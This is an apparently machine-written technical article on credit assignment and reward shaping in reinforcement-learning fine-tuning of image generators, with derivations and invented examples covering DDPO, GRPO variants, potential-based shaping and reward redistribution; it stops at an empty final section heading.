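# Reward shaping and credit assignment in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of image generators

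## How an image generator is trained on a score for the finished image

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a second stage of training for image generators. In the first stage, a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX learns to imitate a large set of captioned images. Models trained this way often produce the wrong number of objects or distorted limbs, which *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes to the gap between the training images and what users want. In the second stage, the generator produces images, a scoring program rates them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely.

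An image generator builds an image in some ten to fifty successive updates, called denoising steps, but the scoring program rates only the finished image. The learning algorithm must therefore assign credit for the result to each step, a problem known as credit assignment. The default is uniform credit, in which every step receives the same signal. The alternatives give each step its own signal, called a step-level reward. Most of them are forms of reward shaping, the practice of adding or rearranging rewards during training to make learning faster.

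### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. Its developers mix real pictures with random noise in varying amounts and train a network to recover the picture. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Write $x_T$ for the noise at the start, $x_0$ for the finished image and $c$ for the prompt. At each step the network takes the present state $x_t$ and computes a mean for the next one, and the sampler draws the next state from a bell curve around that mean:

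$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and a fixed schedule sets $\sigma_t$, the amount of fresh noise. The whole sequence from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is a trajectory.

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) treated this procedure as a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a problem in which an agent makes a sequence of choices. The state is the prompt, step number and noisy image, $(c,t,x_t)$. The action is the next noisy image, $x_{t-1}$. The policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, is the bell curve above. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the finished image's score, $r(x_0,c)$, called the terminal reward.

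Splitting generation into steps makes the necessary probabilities computable. Nobody can calculate the probability that a diffusion model will produce a given finished image, since that would mean summing over every trajectory that ends there. But the probability of one step, given the state before it, is a Gaussian density, which is easy to compute. An earlier approach, reward-weighted regression, did not treat the steps separately. It fine-tuned the model on its own images, with larger weights for better ones, and used a rough bound in place of the true likelihood. Black and colleagues compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three rewards: small file size, large file size and predicted aesthetic quality. For the same number of scored images, the step-by-step method reached higher rewards on all three.

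### Where the score comes from

File size is easy to measure. Human preference is not, and asking people to rate every training image would cost far too much, so researchers train a second network to predict their choices. The raw material is pairwise: a person sees two images for one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry formula links such choices to scores. If images $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person picks $A$ is

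$$P(A\ \text{over}\ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two images with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scoring network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, and the trained network is called a reward model.

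Three of these recur throughout the literature. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 comparisons by paid annotators, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the formula above. PickScore's training data come from a web application where people generated images for their own purposes and picked the one they liked. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used 583,747 of these examples to fine-tune CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, and counted a tie as half a preference for each image. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) stuck with CLIP for HPSv2, fine-tuning it on 798,090 choices among 433,760 images from nine generators and a collection of photographs.

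None of these reward models predicts human preference very well. On unseen pairs of images, PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting which one the user chose, on a measure that gives half a point for some ties and on which guessing scores 56.8%. Human annotators, friends and colleagues of the researchers who did not know what the user had in mind, scored 68.0%. ImageReward got 65.1% of its test comparisons right, about as often as two of its annotators agreed with each other. Part of the error comes from people disagreeing about taste. Still, training raises a noisy estimate of what people like, and a generator can increase its score without making better images, which is called reward hacking.

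The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every image for one prompt would not change any predicted choice, so a score of 22 for a picture of a teapot and 21 for a picture of a horse need not mean that the teapot is the better picture. For this reason, Black and colleagues normalised scores separately for each prompt.

### One number multiplies every step

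Training should raise the expected terminal reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[r(x_0,c)\right]$, where the average runs over images that the generator itself produces. The scoring program may be a black box (an object detector, say, or a file-size counter), so the method cannot depend on differentiating the score. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by differentiating probabilities instead. The probability of a trajectory is a product:

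$$p_\theta(x_T,\dots,x_0\mid c)=p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

For any density, $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Applying this to the expectation turns its gradient back into an expectation, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on $\theta$. Write $g_t$ for the gradient, with respect to $\theta$, of the logarithm of step $t$'s probability. What remains is

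$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\,r\,(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_T)\big]$$

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), the method of Black and colleagues, is based on this gradient. The score $r$ is outside the sum and multiplies every step equally, so uniform credit follows from the derivation.

For a Gaussian step, the gradient term is proportional to $x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$, the random displacement that the sampler added. If the finished image scored well relative to others for the same prompt, the update shifts the network's predicted mean in the direction of that displacement at every step, and if it scored badly, the update shifts the mean the opposite way.

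DDPO generated 256 images per round, each in 50 steps, and its better variant split them into four batches for four successive updates. After the first update the images no longer come from the current policy. To compensate, each step's term carries the ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

which compares the step's probability now with its probability when the image was made. The correction becomes inaccurate as the two policies drift apart, so DDPO also limits the ratio, to within one ten-thousandth of 1.

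### Comparing images within a group

A raw score is a poor multiplier. If all scores lie between 20 and 24, every image looks good and every random nudge gets reinforced, only some a little more than others. The remedy is to subtract a reference level and use the difference, the advantage. Classical methods train another network to predict the reference level. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from work on mathematical reasoning in language models, does without one. It generates a group of $G$ images for the same prompt and measures each against the rest:

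$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The method then maximises, averaged over images and steps,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For an image with a positive advantage, clipping stops the first term from growing once a step is more than $1+\epsilon$ times as probable as before, so raising the probability further on the same batch brings no gain. For a negative advantage, the term stops growing once the step's probability falls below $1-\epsilon$ times its earlier value. The second term penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original generator, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

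The newest open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, posed an obstacle because they are flow-matching models, which add no randomness during generation. Let $s$ be continuous time, with $s=1$ for pure noise and $s=0$ for the image. During training, the noisy state is $x_s=(1-s)x_0+s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and the network learns the velocity $v=\varepsilon-x_0$. Generation follows this velocity backwards from noise to image through an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the same starting noise always produces the same image. There are then no random changes to reinforce and no usable step probabilities for the ratio $\rho_t$.

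Two groups solved this in May 2025 in much the same manner. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced the ODE by a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which injects fresh noise at each step. Over a short interval $\delta$ the update is

$$x_{s-\delta}=x_s-v\,\delta-\frac{\sigma_s^2\,\delta}{2s}\,\hat\varepsilon+\sigma_s\sqrt{\delta}\;\xi,\qquad \hat\varepsilon=x_s+(1-s)\,v$$

The term $v\,\delta$ is the same deterministic step as before. The last term adds new Gaussian noise $\xi$, which alone would make the states noisier than those the network was trained on at time $s-\delta$. The third term compensates by removing some of the existing noise, which the network estimates as $\hat\varepsilon$. This removal lowers the noise variance by roughly $\sigma_s^2\delta$, and the new noise adds the same amount back. Liu and colleagues use the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes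 how a probability density changes over time, to prove that the SDE and the ODE have exactly the same distribution of states at every moment.

The proof assumes infinitely small steps. With 40 steps, the two samplers gave images that looked the same, but with 10, the stochastic one blurred fine detail and shifted colours. Liu and colleagues still trained on the 10-step images, then used 40 steps for testing. Training ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward, presumably because a group of equally blurred images can still be ranked. The amount of noise mattered more than the number of steps. Too little noise slowed learning, and far too much ruined the images until the reward was zero.

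*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives stochastic samplers for both diffusion and flow-matching models and also applies them to video. It starts all images in a group from the same noise, because separate starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training on video. It updates the network on only a subset of the steps and, like Flow-GRPO, applies one advantage to all of them. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised the average score on the HPS reward model (version 2.1) from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297. DDPO also gives every step equal credit, so the improvement must have come from something other than how credit is divided among steps.

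Xue and colleagues saw little difference without the KL penalty and left it out, but it helped considerably in the Flow-GRPO experiments. One reward in those experiments was GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image has the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Despite its faults, uniform credit raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on this hard test from 63% to 95%, with or without the penalty. However, a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, image quality held up without the penalty, but different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures.

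### What uniform credit costs

On average, it is not an error to give a sharpening step at the end the same signal as the step that placed the main object. The reason can be derived in two short steps. Let the value function $V(x_t)$ be the expected terminal reward if the current policy finishes the image from $x_t$, with $g_t=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ as before.

Start with the past. Given $x_t$, the average of $g_t$ is zero, because the probabilities of all possible next states must add up to one however $\theta$ changes. Anything already fixed before the step therefore contributes nothing on average when it multiplies $g_t$, and one may subtract $V(x_t)$ from the score for free. Now the future. Once $x_{t-1}$ is known, the score still depends on the noise in the remaining steps, but averaging over that noise gives $V(x_{t-1})$. Together,

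$$\mathbb E\left[g_t\,r\right]=\mathbb E\left[g_t\,\big(V(x_{t-1})-V(x_t)\big)\right]$$

The difference on the right is the change in prospects that this one step brought about, which is exactly what a perfect judge of steps would award. Uniform credit thus has the same expected gradient as perfect step-by-step credit. (An invented step-level reward has no such guarantee, and only certain kinds of shaping leave the best policy unchanged.)

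The cost is variance. Since $V(x_0)$ is the score itself, the score splits into the prospects of the starting noise plus the changes made by all the steps:

$$r=V(x_T)+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(V(x_{k-1})-V(x_k)\big)$$

For a given prompt these parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The signal for step $t$ contains the part due to that step plus all the others, which are noise for that step. If 50 steps contributed equally, each would account for at most a fiftieth of the variance in the score. Averaging over more images cancels this noise but takes more computing time. Using the same initial noise for every image in a group, as in DanceGRPO, removes $V(x_T)$ from comparisons within the group and makes them somewhat less noisy.

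The exact result holds for the plain gradient, on images from the current policy. GRPO departs from it in a few ways. Each image's own score enters the group mean, which multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$, or 23/24 for Flow-GRPO's groups of 24. This is harmless. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores hardly differ, and clipping discards some updates. Both bias the gradient, but they would do so even if each step had its own signal.

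In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) criticise uniform credit for "rewarding mistakes that get corrected". For example, an early step may give an object the wrong colour and later steps may correct it. If the finished image scores well, the update reinforces the early mistake along with the other steps. They show two trajectories for the same prompt that end near the same score, although the estimated reward dips and recovers at different points in each.

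In the following invented example, a mistake is sometimes rewarded because later steps repair it, but training still makes the mistake less likely in the long run. Suppose the first step gets the colour right half the time. The finished image is correct in 90% of cases after a right start and 50% after a wrong one. A correct image scores 1 and any other scores 0, so the average score is 0.7. The advantage is the score minus this average. A wrong start that is later repaired therefore gets an advantage of +0.3, but the half that go unrepaired get −0.7, so wrong starts average −0.2. Right starts average +0.2. A perfect judge of the first step would give the same figures, because the chance of a correct image is 0.7 before that step, 0.9 after a right start and 0.5 after a wrong one.

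The objection is correct for a single image. The credit for a wrong start is either +0.3 or −0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it takes about 25 wrong starts for the average to lie two standard errors below zero. This is the variance problem again, since in a smaller batch later steps may happen to repair enough mistakes that the update makes wrong starts more likely. If later steps repaired every mistake, the average credit for a wrong start would be zero, which is also correct because the objective scores only the finished image.

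*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey that counts more than 200 papers in the field, criticizes uniform credit for two reasons: it gives early and late steps the same weight despite their different contributions, and the gradient has high variance. Only the second is a separate fault, because the expected gradient at each step already reflects what that step contributed, even though every step has the same multiplier.

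### Why some steps may matter more

If every step had the same kind of influence, better credit assignment could do little except reduce noise evenly. There are reasons to think that they differ. Savani and colleagues give an argument from spatial frequency, the fineness of detail in a picture: low frequencies carry layout and large shapes, high frequencies carry edges and texture. In natural pictures the power at frequency $k$ falls off as $|k|^{-\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$, while Gaussian noise has equal power everywhere. In the mixture $x_s=(1-s)x_0+s\varepsilon$ the ratio of signal to noise at frequency $k$ is therefore

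$$\mathrm{SNR}_s(k)=\Big(\frac{1-s}{s}\Big)^2\frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

As $s$ falls from 1 to 0, the first factor grows and lifts frequencies above the noise one after another, starting with the lowest. For example, if $\alpha=2$ and frequency is measured in units such that the ratio at $k=1$ reaches 1 at $s=0.5$, detail ten times finer reaches that ratio only at $s\approx0.09$. The image therefore forms from coarse to fine, and a step near the end can hardly move an object from left to right.

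This is a sound argument about what a step can change, but it leaves open which changes affect the reward model's score. A score for the correct number of objects presumably depends on the early steps, and a score for sharpness on the late ones.

Savani and colleagues also directly measured how much each denoising step changes the estimated reward. Before and after each step, they had the generator predict the finished image from the noisy state and scored the prediction with PickScore. The step's gain is the second score minus the first. Across 256 GenEval prompts, the average size of the gains was largest at the start and shrank during denoising. They conclude that early decisions about composition drive most of the improvement in reward, and they use the gains as a training signal.

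The measurement does not fully support the conclusion. It averages absolute values, so a step that helped half the images and hurt the other half equally would register as a large gain even though the images did not improve on average. Some of the early change in score may also be common to every image, and a shared change is no reason to credit one image over another. A prediction made from near-pure noise is blurry, and its score can be expected to rise as it sharpens, whatever the final image. The true value function has no such drift, because under a fixed policy an image's expected final score stays the same on average from one step to the next.

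An observation by Xu and colleagues supports this. They used ImageReward to score predicted images for one prompt, with several starting noises, along 40 denoising steps. Every prediction scored low until about step 15. The better images then began to stand out, but only from about step 30 did the scores generally separate good images from bad. This test used one prompt and an older generator, and it doesn't prove that the late steps decide the outcome. An early step may well have fixed the layout already, when a reward model built for finished pictures had only a blurry image to score.

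## When added step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Uniform credit is correct on average but noisy. Adding rewards for individual steps can reduce the noise, but it can also teach the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning the reward again on every lap.

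Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a 3-point bonus, a move forward gains 2 points overall and a move back loses 1, so a learner that shuttles back and forth for long enough collects more than 100 points. Subtracting 3 points for each move back removes this incentive, because a move forward followed by a move back then loses 2 points in total, as it did without the bonus.

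The same repair can be described as assigning the positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewarding each move with the change in that number. A function that assigns each state a number in this way is called a potential, and rewarding the change is called potential-based shaping.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that bonuses of this kind leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. Let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay, and let $\Phi$ be the potential. For the denoising step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ the bonus is

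$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t-1})-\Phi(x_t)$$

An image generator takes a fixed number of steps, $T$, which makes the proof short. Add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,T-t}F_t=\gamma^{T}\Phi(x_0)-\Phi(x_T)$$

For every state between the first and the last, the step that arrives at the state adds its potential and the step that leaves subtracts it with the same discount, so the two terms cancel.

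The term $\Phi(x_T)$ depends only on the starting noise, which the generator does not choose. If $\Phi(x_0)$ is the same for every finished image, the bonuses therefore change every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the best policy stays best. The other policies keep their order too, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also implies. Their order matters in practice because fine-tuning improves the policy but never reaches the best one.

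Shaping can change the best policy if finished images have different potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, moving to the first gives a shaped reward of $1000\gamma$, and moving to the second gives $100+10\gamma$. The learner therefore prefers the first end state, which has no reward of its own, whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 10/99. Grześ prevents this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a trajectory ends. He adds that the potential may change during training, under fairly mild conditions, which helps when the potential is itself a network that is still being trained.

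Image generators need this remedy because every finished image is a different end state. Suppose a developer trains a generator on PickScore and uses an estimate of sharpness as the potential to speed up training. If the potential also applies to the finished image, the bonuses add up to the final sharpness minus the initial estimate, so the developer is in effect training the generator on PickScore plus sharpness. With $\Phi(x_0)=0$, the last step subtracts any gain in estimated sharpness that the earlier steps were rewarded for.

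A more natural potential is an estimate of the final score. Savani and colleagues' gains, for example, are differences between such estimates. With $\gamma=1$, the developer can either keep the terminal reward $r$ and set $\Phi(x_0)=0$, or drop the terminal reward, set $\Phi(x_0)=r$ and use only the gains as rewards. Either way, the last step's reward is $r-\Phi(x_1)$ and the trajectory's total reward is $r-\Phi(x_T)$. Keeping the terminal reward and also setting $\Phi(x_0)=r$ would count the score twice, which would halve the relative strength of a KL penalty but do no harm without one.

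Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the rewards, except rescaling them all by a positive factor, leaves the best policy unchanged in every decision problem. Another kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but showing this requires further assumptions about the task.

For denoising with $\gamma=1$, the converse can be derived directly, without their general proof. If bonuses depend only on the states before and after a step, and never alter the comparison between two trajectories from the same starting noise, then every way of finishing an image from $x_t$ must collect the same total bonus $R(x_t)$, with $R(x_0)=0$. The bonus for one step is the decrease in this remaining total, $R(x_t)-R(x_{t-1})$, which is the potential form with $\Phi=-R$. If two trajectories from the same noise instead collect different totals and end in different images, some terminal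 reward is slightly higher for the image with the smaller total bonus, and adding the bonuses reverses the comparison.

Denoising can't return to an earlier state, as the bicycle could, because the state includes the step number, which only decreases. But step rewards of the wrong form can still change which policy is best. Suppose the generator receives the estimated score after every step as a reward, rather than the change in the estimate. It would learn to produce high estimates early, even if the final image is worse. A trajectory with estimates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 earns 1.8, while one with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 earns only 1.5, although it ends in a much better image.

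### Shaping as a baseline

The theorem says where learning should end up, but it says little about how shaping affects a single update. A policy-gradient method often multiplies each step's gradient term by the rewards from that step onwards, because the step cannot affect rewards already paid. With $\gamma=1$ and zero potential for finished images, the rewards from $x_t$ onwards are

$$r+\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(\Phi(x_{k-1})-\Phi(x_k)\big)=r-\Phi(x_t)$$

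Shaping only subtracts $\Phi(x_t)$ from the score. Like $V(x_t)$, this number is a baseline. It depends only on the state before the step, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient. This holds for any potential, even a useless one. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) make the same point for decision problems in general in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Shaping lowers the value of a state and the value of every action in that state by the same $\Phi$, so the advantage, their difference, doesn't change.

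The potential can still lower or raise the variance of the training signal, depending on how good it is. GRPO already uses the group average as a baseline, but this average is the same for every image from a prompt at every step. A potential can also account for how well a particular image is turning out.

Even a perfect potential leaves much of the noise in place, because the difference $r-V(x_t)$ still includes the changes in expected reward from all later steps. If, in an idealised case, 50 steps contribute equally to the variance of the score, the signal for the first step contains 50 contributions and the signal for the last step contains one, an average of 25.5. A perfect potential would then remove only about half the variance from the signals. To remove the rest, a method must either average over several ways of finishing the image or stop counting later rewards.

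### The gain of a single step

If training ignores later rewards, the signal for a step is just its gain in potential, $\Phi(x_{t-1})-\Phi(x_t)$, with $\Phi(x_0)=r$ for the last step. This removes all the noise from later steps but makes the result depend on the quality of the potential.

To see how, write the potential as the true value function plus an error, $\Phi(x)=V(x)+e(x)$. Then

$$\Phi(x_{t-1})-\Phi(x_t)=\big[V(x_{t-1})-V(x_t)\big]+e(x_{t-1})-e(x_t)$$

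The bracket is the true advantage of the step, because in denoising the action is the next state and so its value is $V(x_{t-1})$. The gain equals this advantage on every possible step only if the error is the same before and after each step. The error is zero for the finished image, whose score is known, so it must then be zero everywhere, which means the potential is the value function.

Schulman and colleagues state the corresponding result for the gradient, which is biased under the one-step signal unless the value function is correct. Splitting the error in two, as above, shows that this condition is slightly too strict. The error before the step, $e(x_t)$, acts as a baseline and adds no bias. The error after the step, $e(x_{t-1})$, depends on what the generator has just done, so it causes a bias of $\mathbb E[g_t\,e(x_{t-1})]$. This bias is zero if the error at a given step is the same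 for every image of a prompt.

This matters for scores of predicted images, which tend to rise as the blur clears. If blur lowered every image's score by the same amount, gains would still give the right gradient. The gradient can be wrong when blur lowers some images' scores more than others. This could easily happen if the reward depended on details such as small lettering, which a blurry prediction can't show.

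This invented example compares the two signals. An unfinished image has an estimated score of 0.5, and the next step has two possible outcomes.

| Choice | Estimate after the step | Final score | Gain of the step | Final score minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.40 |

A has the larger one-step gain, but B leads to a higher total reward. The improvement from 0.4 to 0.9 after B counts entirely towards the later step, even if choosing B made it possible.

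Which signal is right depends on whether 0.4 was a fair estimate of B's average score. If B always leads to a score of 0.9, the estimate was far too low. Training on gains then teaches the generator to avoid its better option, and using more images won't correct this. If B instead leads to 0.9 in a third of cases and to 0.15 in the rest, its average is 0.4, so the estimate was exact and this image simply scored above average. In that case, if A's 0.6 is also a fair estimate, the gains identify the better choice from a single image, while the total reward has to be averaged over many.

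Generalized advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, is a compromise between these signals. It adds later gains to the present one but shrinks them by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. For denoising, with $\gamma=1$ and $\Phi(x_0)=r$, the signal is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{\,t-k}\big(\Phi(x_{k-1})-\Phi(x_k)\big)$$

This signal is the one-step gain when $\lambda=0$ and $r-\Phi(x_t)$ when $\lambda=1$. In the example, A receives $0.1+0.05\lambda$ and B receives $-0.1+0.5\lambda$, so B's signal is larger once $\lambda$ exceeds 4/9.

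Schulman and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots, using a second network that learned the value function during training. They argue that values of $\lambda$ below 1 introduce little bias if this network is reasonably accurate. They consider bias more dangerous than variance, since bias can make learning settle on a policy that isn't even a local optimum, however many samples it gets. Their argument about small bias does not necessarily apply to a reward model that scores predicted images, such as PickScore, which was not trained to predict the average final score from a half-finished image.

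### Splitting the score among the steps

A method can also divide the terminal reward into shares, one for each step, instead of adding a bonus. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) call this reward redistribution in *RUDDER*. As long as the shares on every trajectory add up to the original score, every policy keeps its expected return and the best policies remain the same, even if the rule for dividing the score is quite arbitrary. CoCA, which divides the score according to each step's progress towards the finished image, is also claimed to be consistent with the original objective.

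The final score can be divided among the steps in several ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that gives every step an equal share and another that trains a network to output a reward for each step, so that the rewards add up as closely as possible to the observed score. Because that sum is only approximate, the second method isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. RUDDER trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict the final score, then gives each step a reward equal to the change it caused in the prediction.

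A learner can learn the same best policy at very different speeds under two different redistributions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the later shares sum to zero on average. Each step's share then reflects the step's full expected effect. They prove that the average share must then equal the difference between the values of two successive actions. For denoising, this difference is $V(x_{t-1})-V(x_t)$, which is again the true advantage.

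On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than a method that averages observed returns, and exponentially faster than potential-based shaping. Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain that shaping uses a fixed potential and keeps the delayed reward, so later rewards still matter. This is a fair criticism of a fixed potential, but if $\Phi$ is the current policy's value function and is zero at the end of the episode, the expected later rewards are also zero under shaping, as Schulman and colleagues point out. For both RUDDER and this kind of shaping, the hard part is learning the value function or something close to it.

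The guarantee for redistribution applies to the sum of all the shares, but a training method may use only part of that sum. A method that uses each step's own share and drops the later ones is correct when the average of the later shares does not depend on the step just taken, for example when it is always zero. Some versions of the method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues estimate the dropped shares and add them back.

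Dropping the earlier shares may not be safe if the rule calculates them from the finished image, because a step can then change those shares even though it cannot change what happened before it. Such shares do not meet Schulman and colleagues' condition for a baseline, which is that it depend only on states and actions that came before the present action.

In a second invented example, two images have the same history until the last step, which produces a finished image with a score of either 1.0 or 0.8. A rule based on the finished images assigns the last step a 0.2 share of the first score and a 0.5 share of the second, so the step earns 0.20 for the better image and 0.40 for the worse one. If both outcomes are equally likely, subtracting the average gives advantages of −0.10 for the better image and +0.10 for the worse one. The true advantages are +0.10 and −0.10, so the update makes the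 better image less likely.

The earlier steps received the missing reward, 0.80 for the first image and 0.40 for the second. Adding these amounts restores the totals of 1.0 and 0.8 and the correct order. Because the last step determined how much the earlier steps received, dropping their shares biases the update, even though all the shares add up to the total reward.

RUDDER's preferred rule avoids this problem because each prediction uses only the sequence so far, and the earlier shares are fixed before the next step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered rules that use information from later in the sequence, but rejected them mainly because the resulting rewards would be noisy. The example shows that such rules can also introduce bias.

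Splitting the final score $r$ equally over $T$ steps gives each step $r/T$, which still depends on the finished image. If a method credits each step with only its own share, the result is uniform credit scaled down by a factor of $T$. If it instead credits each step with the sum of its own share and all later ones, the first of 50 steps receives the whole score and the last receives a fiftieth of it. Each step's training signal still points in the right direction on average, but earlier steps get more weight.

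### Unequal weights in a shared network

Whether unequal step weights change the result depends on how the steps share parameters. Let $G_t=\mathbb E[g_t\,r]$ be step $t$'s contribution to the expected gradient. Uniform credit updates the parameters along $\sum_t G_t$. A method that gives each step a fixed positive weight $w_t$, such as discounting, updates them along $\sum_t w_tG_t$. The derivation below concerns stationary points, the parameter values at which the expected update is zero.

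First suppose that every step had its own parameters. The update for the parameters of step $t$ would be $w_tG_t$ instead of $G_t$, and one is zero exactly when the other is. The stationary points would therefore stay the same, although weighting would make some steps learn faster than others and might lead learning to a different stationary point.

A real generator uses one network for all the steps. At a stationary point of the original objective, the $G_t$ sum to zero, but the individual $G_t$ may not be zero, since some steps may pull a parameter up while others pull it down. Unequal weights upset this balance. For example, suppose an early step pulls a parameter $\theta$ towards 1 with strength $1-\theta$ and a late step pulls it towards 0 with strength $\theta$. With equal weights, the pulls balance at $\theta=1/2$. If the early step counts double, they balance at $\theta=2/3$. This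 new stationary point is worse under the original objective, and more training will not correct it.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, analyse a related shortcut in ordinary reinforcement learning. When the objective discounts later rewards, the correct gradient also contains a factor that gives later steps less weight. All eight popular algorithms they reviewed omit this factor, and they prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, a learner makes two choices, each with its own parameter, and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. The update equals the gradient of the undiscounted reward, except that $\gamma$ multiplies its first component. It therefore isn't a gradient when $\gamma$ is below 1, but it still moves both parameters in the right direction as long as $\gamma$ is above 0.

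In Nota and Thomas's second example, all states share one parameter, and the learner ends up with the worst possible policy. Always picking the first option gives three rewards per episode of +1, −2 and +100, while always picking the second gives −1, +2 and −100. They set $\gamma=0$, so the stated objective counts only the first reward, and each state's signal is its own immediate reward. If $p$ is the probability of the first option, the first state's signal raises $p$ with strength $2p(1-p)$, and the second state's signal lowers it with strength $4p(1-p)$. The choice in the last state has no effect on the reward. The learner therefore settles on the second option, which gives the lowest first reward and the lowest total. With separate parameters, it would have learned to pick the first option in the first state, which is all the stated objective requires.

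The same thing could happen to a generator trained on one-step gains, because each step's training signal is again its own immediate reward. If the potential is the value function, the gains are true advantages and the problem does not arise. With a poor potential, misleading gains at one step can outweigh correct gains at another in the parameters the steps share.

Image generators lie between the two extremes. The network receives the step number as an input, so it can learn partly different behaviour for different steps. If it is flexible enough to bring each $G_t$ to zero, fixed weights do not change that solution. How closely a fine-tuned generator approaches this case is an empirical question. Fine-tuning usually stops long before the updates reach zero, so the weights still affect which steps have changed most, even when the steps do not conflict.

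With a KL penalty, the weights affect the best policy even when each step has separate parameters. If $w_t$ multiplies the reward signal at step $t$ but not the penalty, doubling $w_t$ shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as halving the penalty at that step. The generator will therefore move further from the original model at heavily weighted steps. This applies to Flow-GRPO, which uses a KL penalty, but not to DanceGRPO.

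A method can also introduce weights unintentionally. Suppose it compares the gains at each step across a group of images and divides them by their standard deviation. Steps where the gains hardly differ then receive a larger multiplier. Even if the gains are exact, the result is a weighted sum of the $G_t$, with weights that change during training.

The results of Nota and Thomas have limited implications for image generators. Their theorem concerns the expected update on fresh samples from the current policy. It does not rule out that a clipped objective on a fixed batch, like the one GRPO uses, has a proper gradient for that batch. Nota and Thomas also acknowledge that algorithms with the shortcut work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the shortcut's bias relative to the undiscounted gradient is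 at most proportional to $1-\gamma$, so it vanishes as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

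## Weighting the steps by a preset schedule

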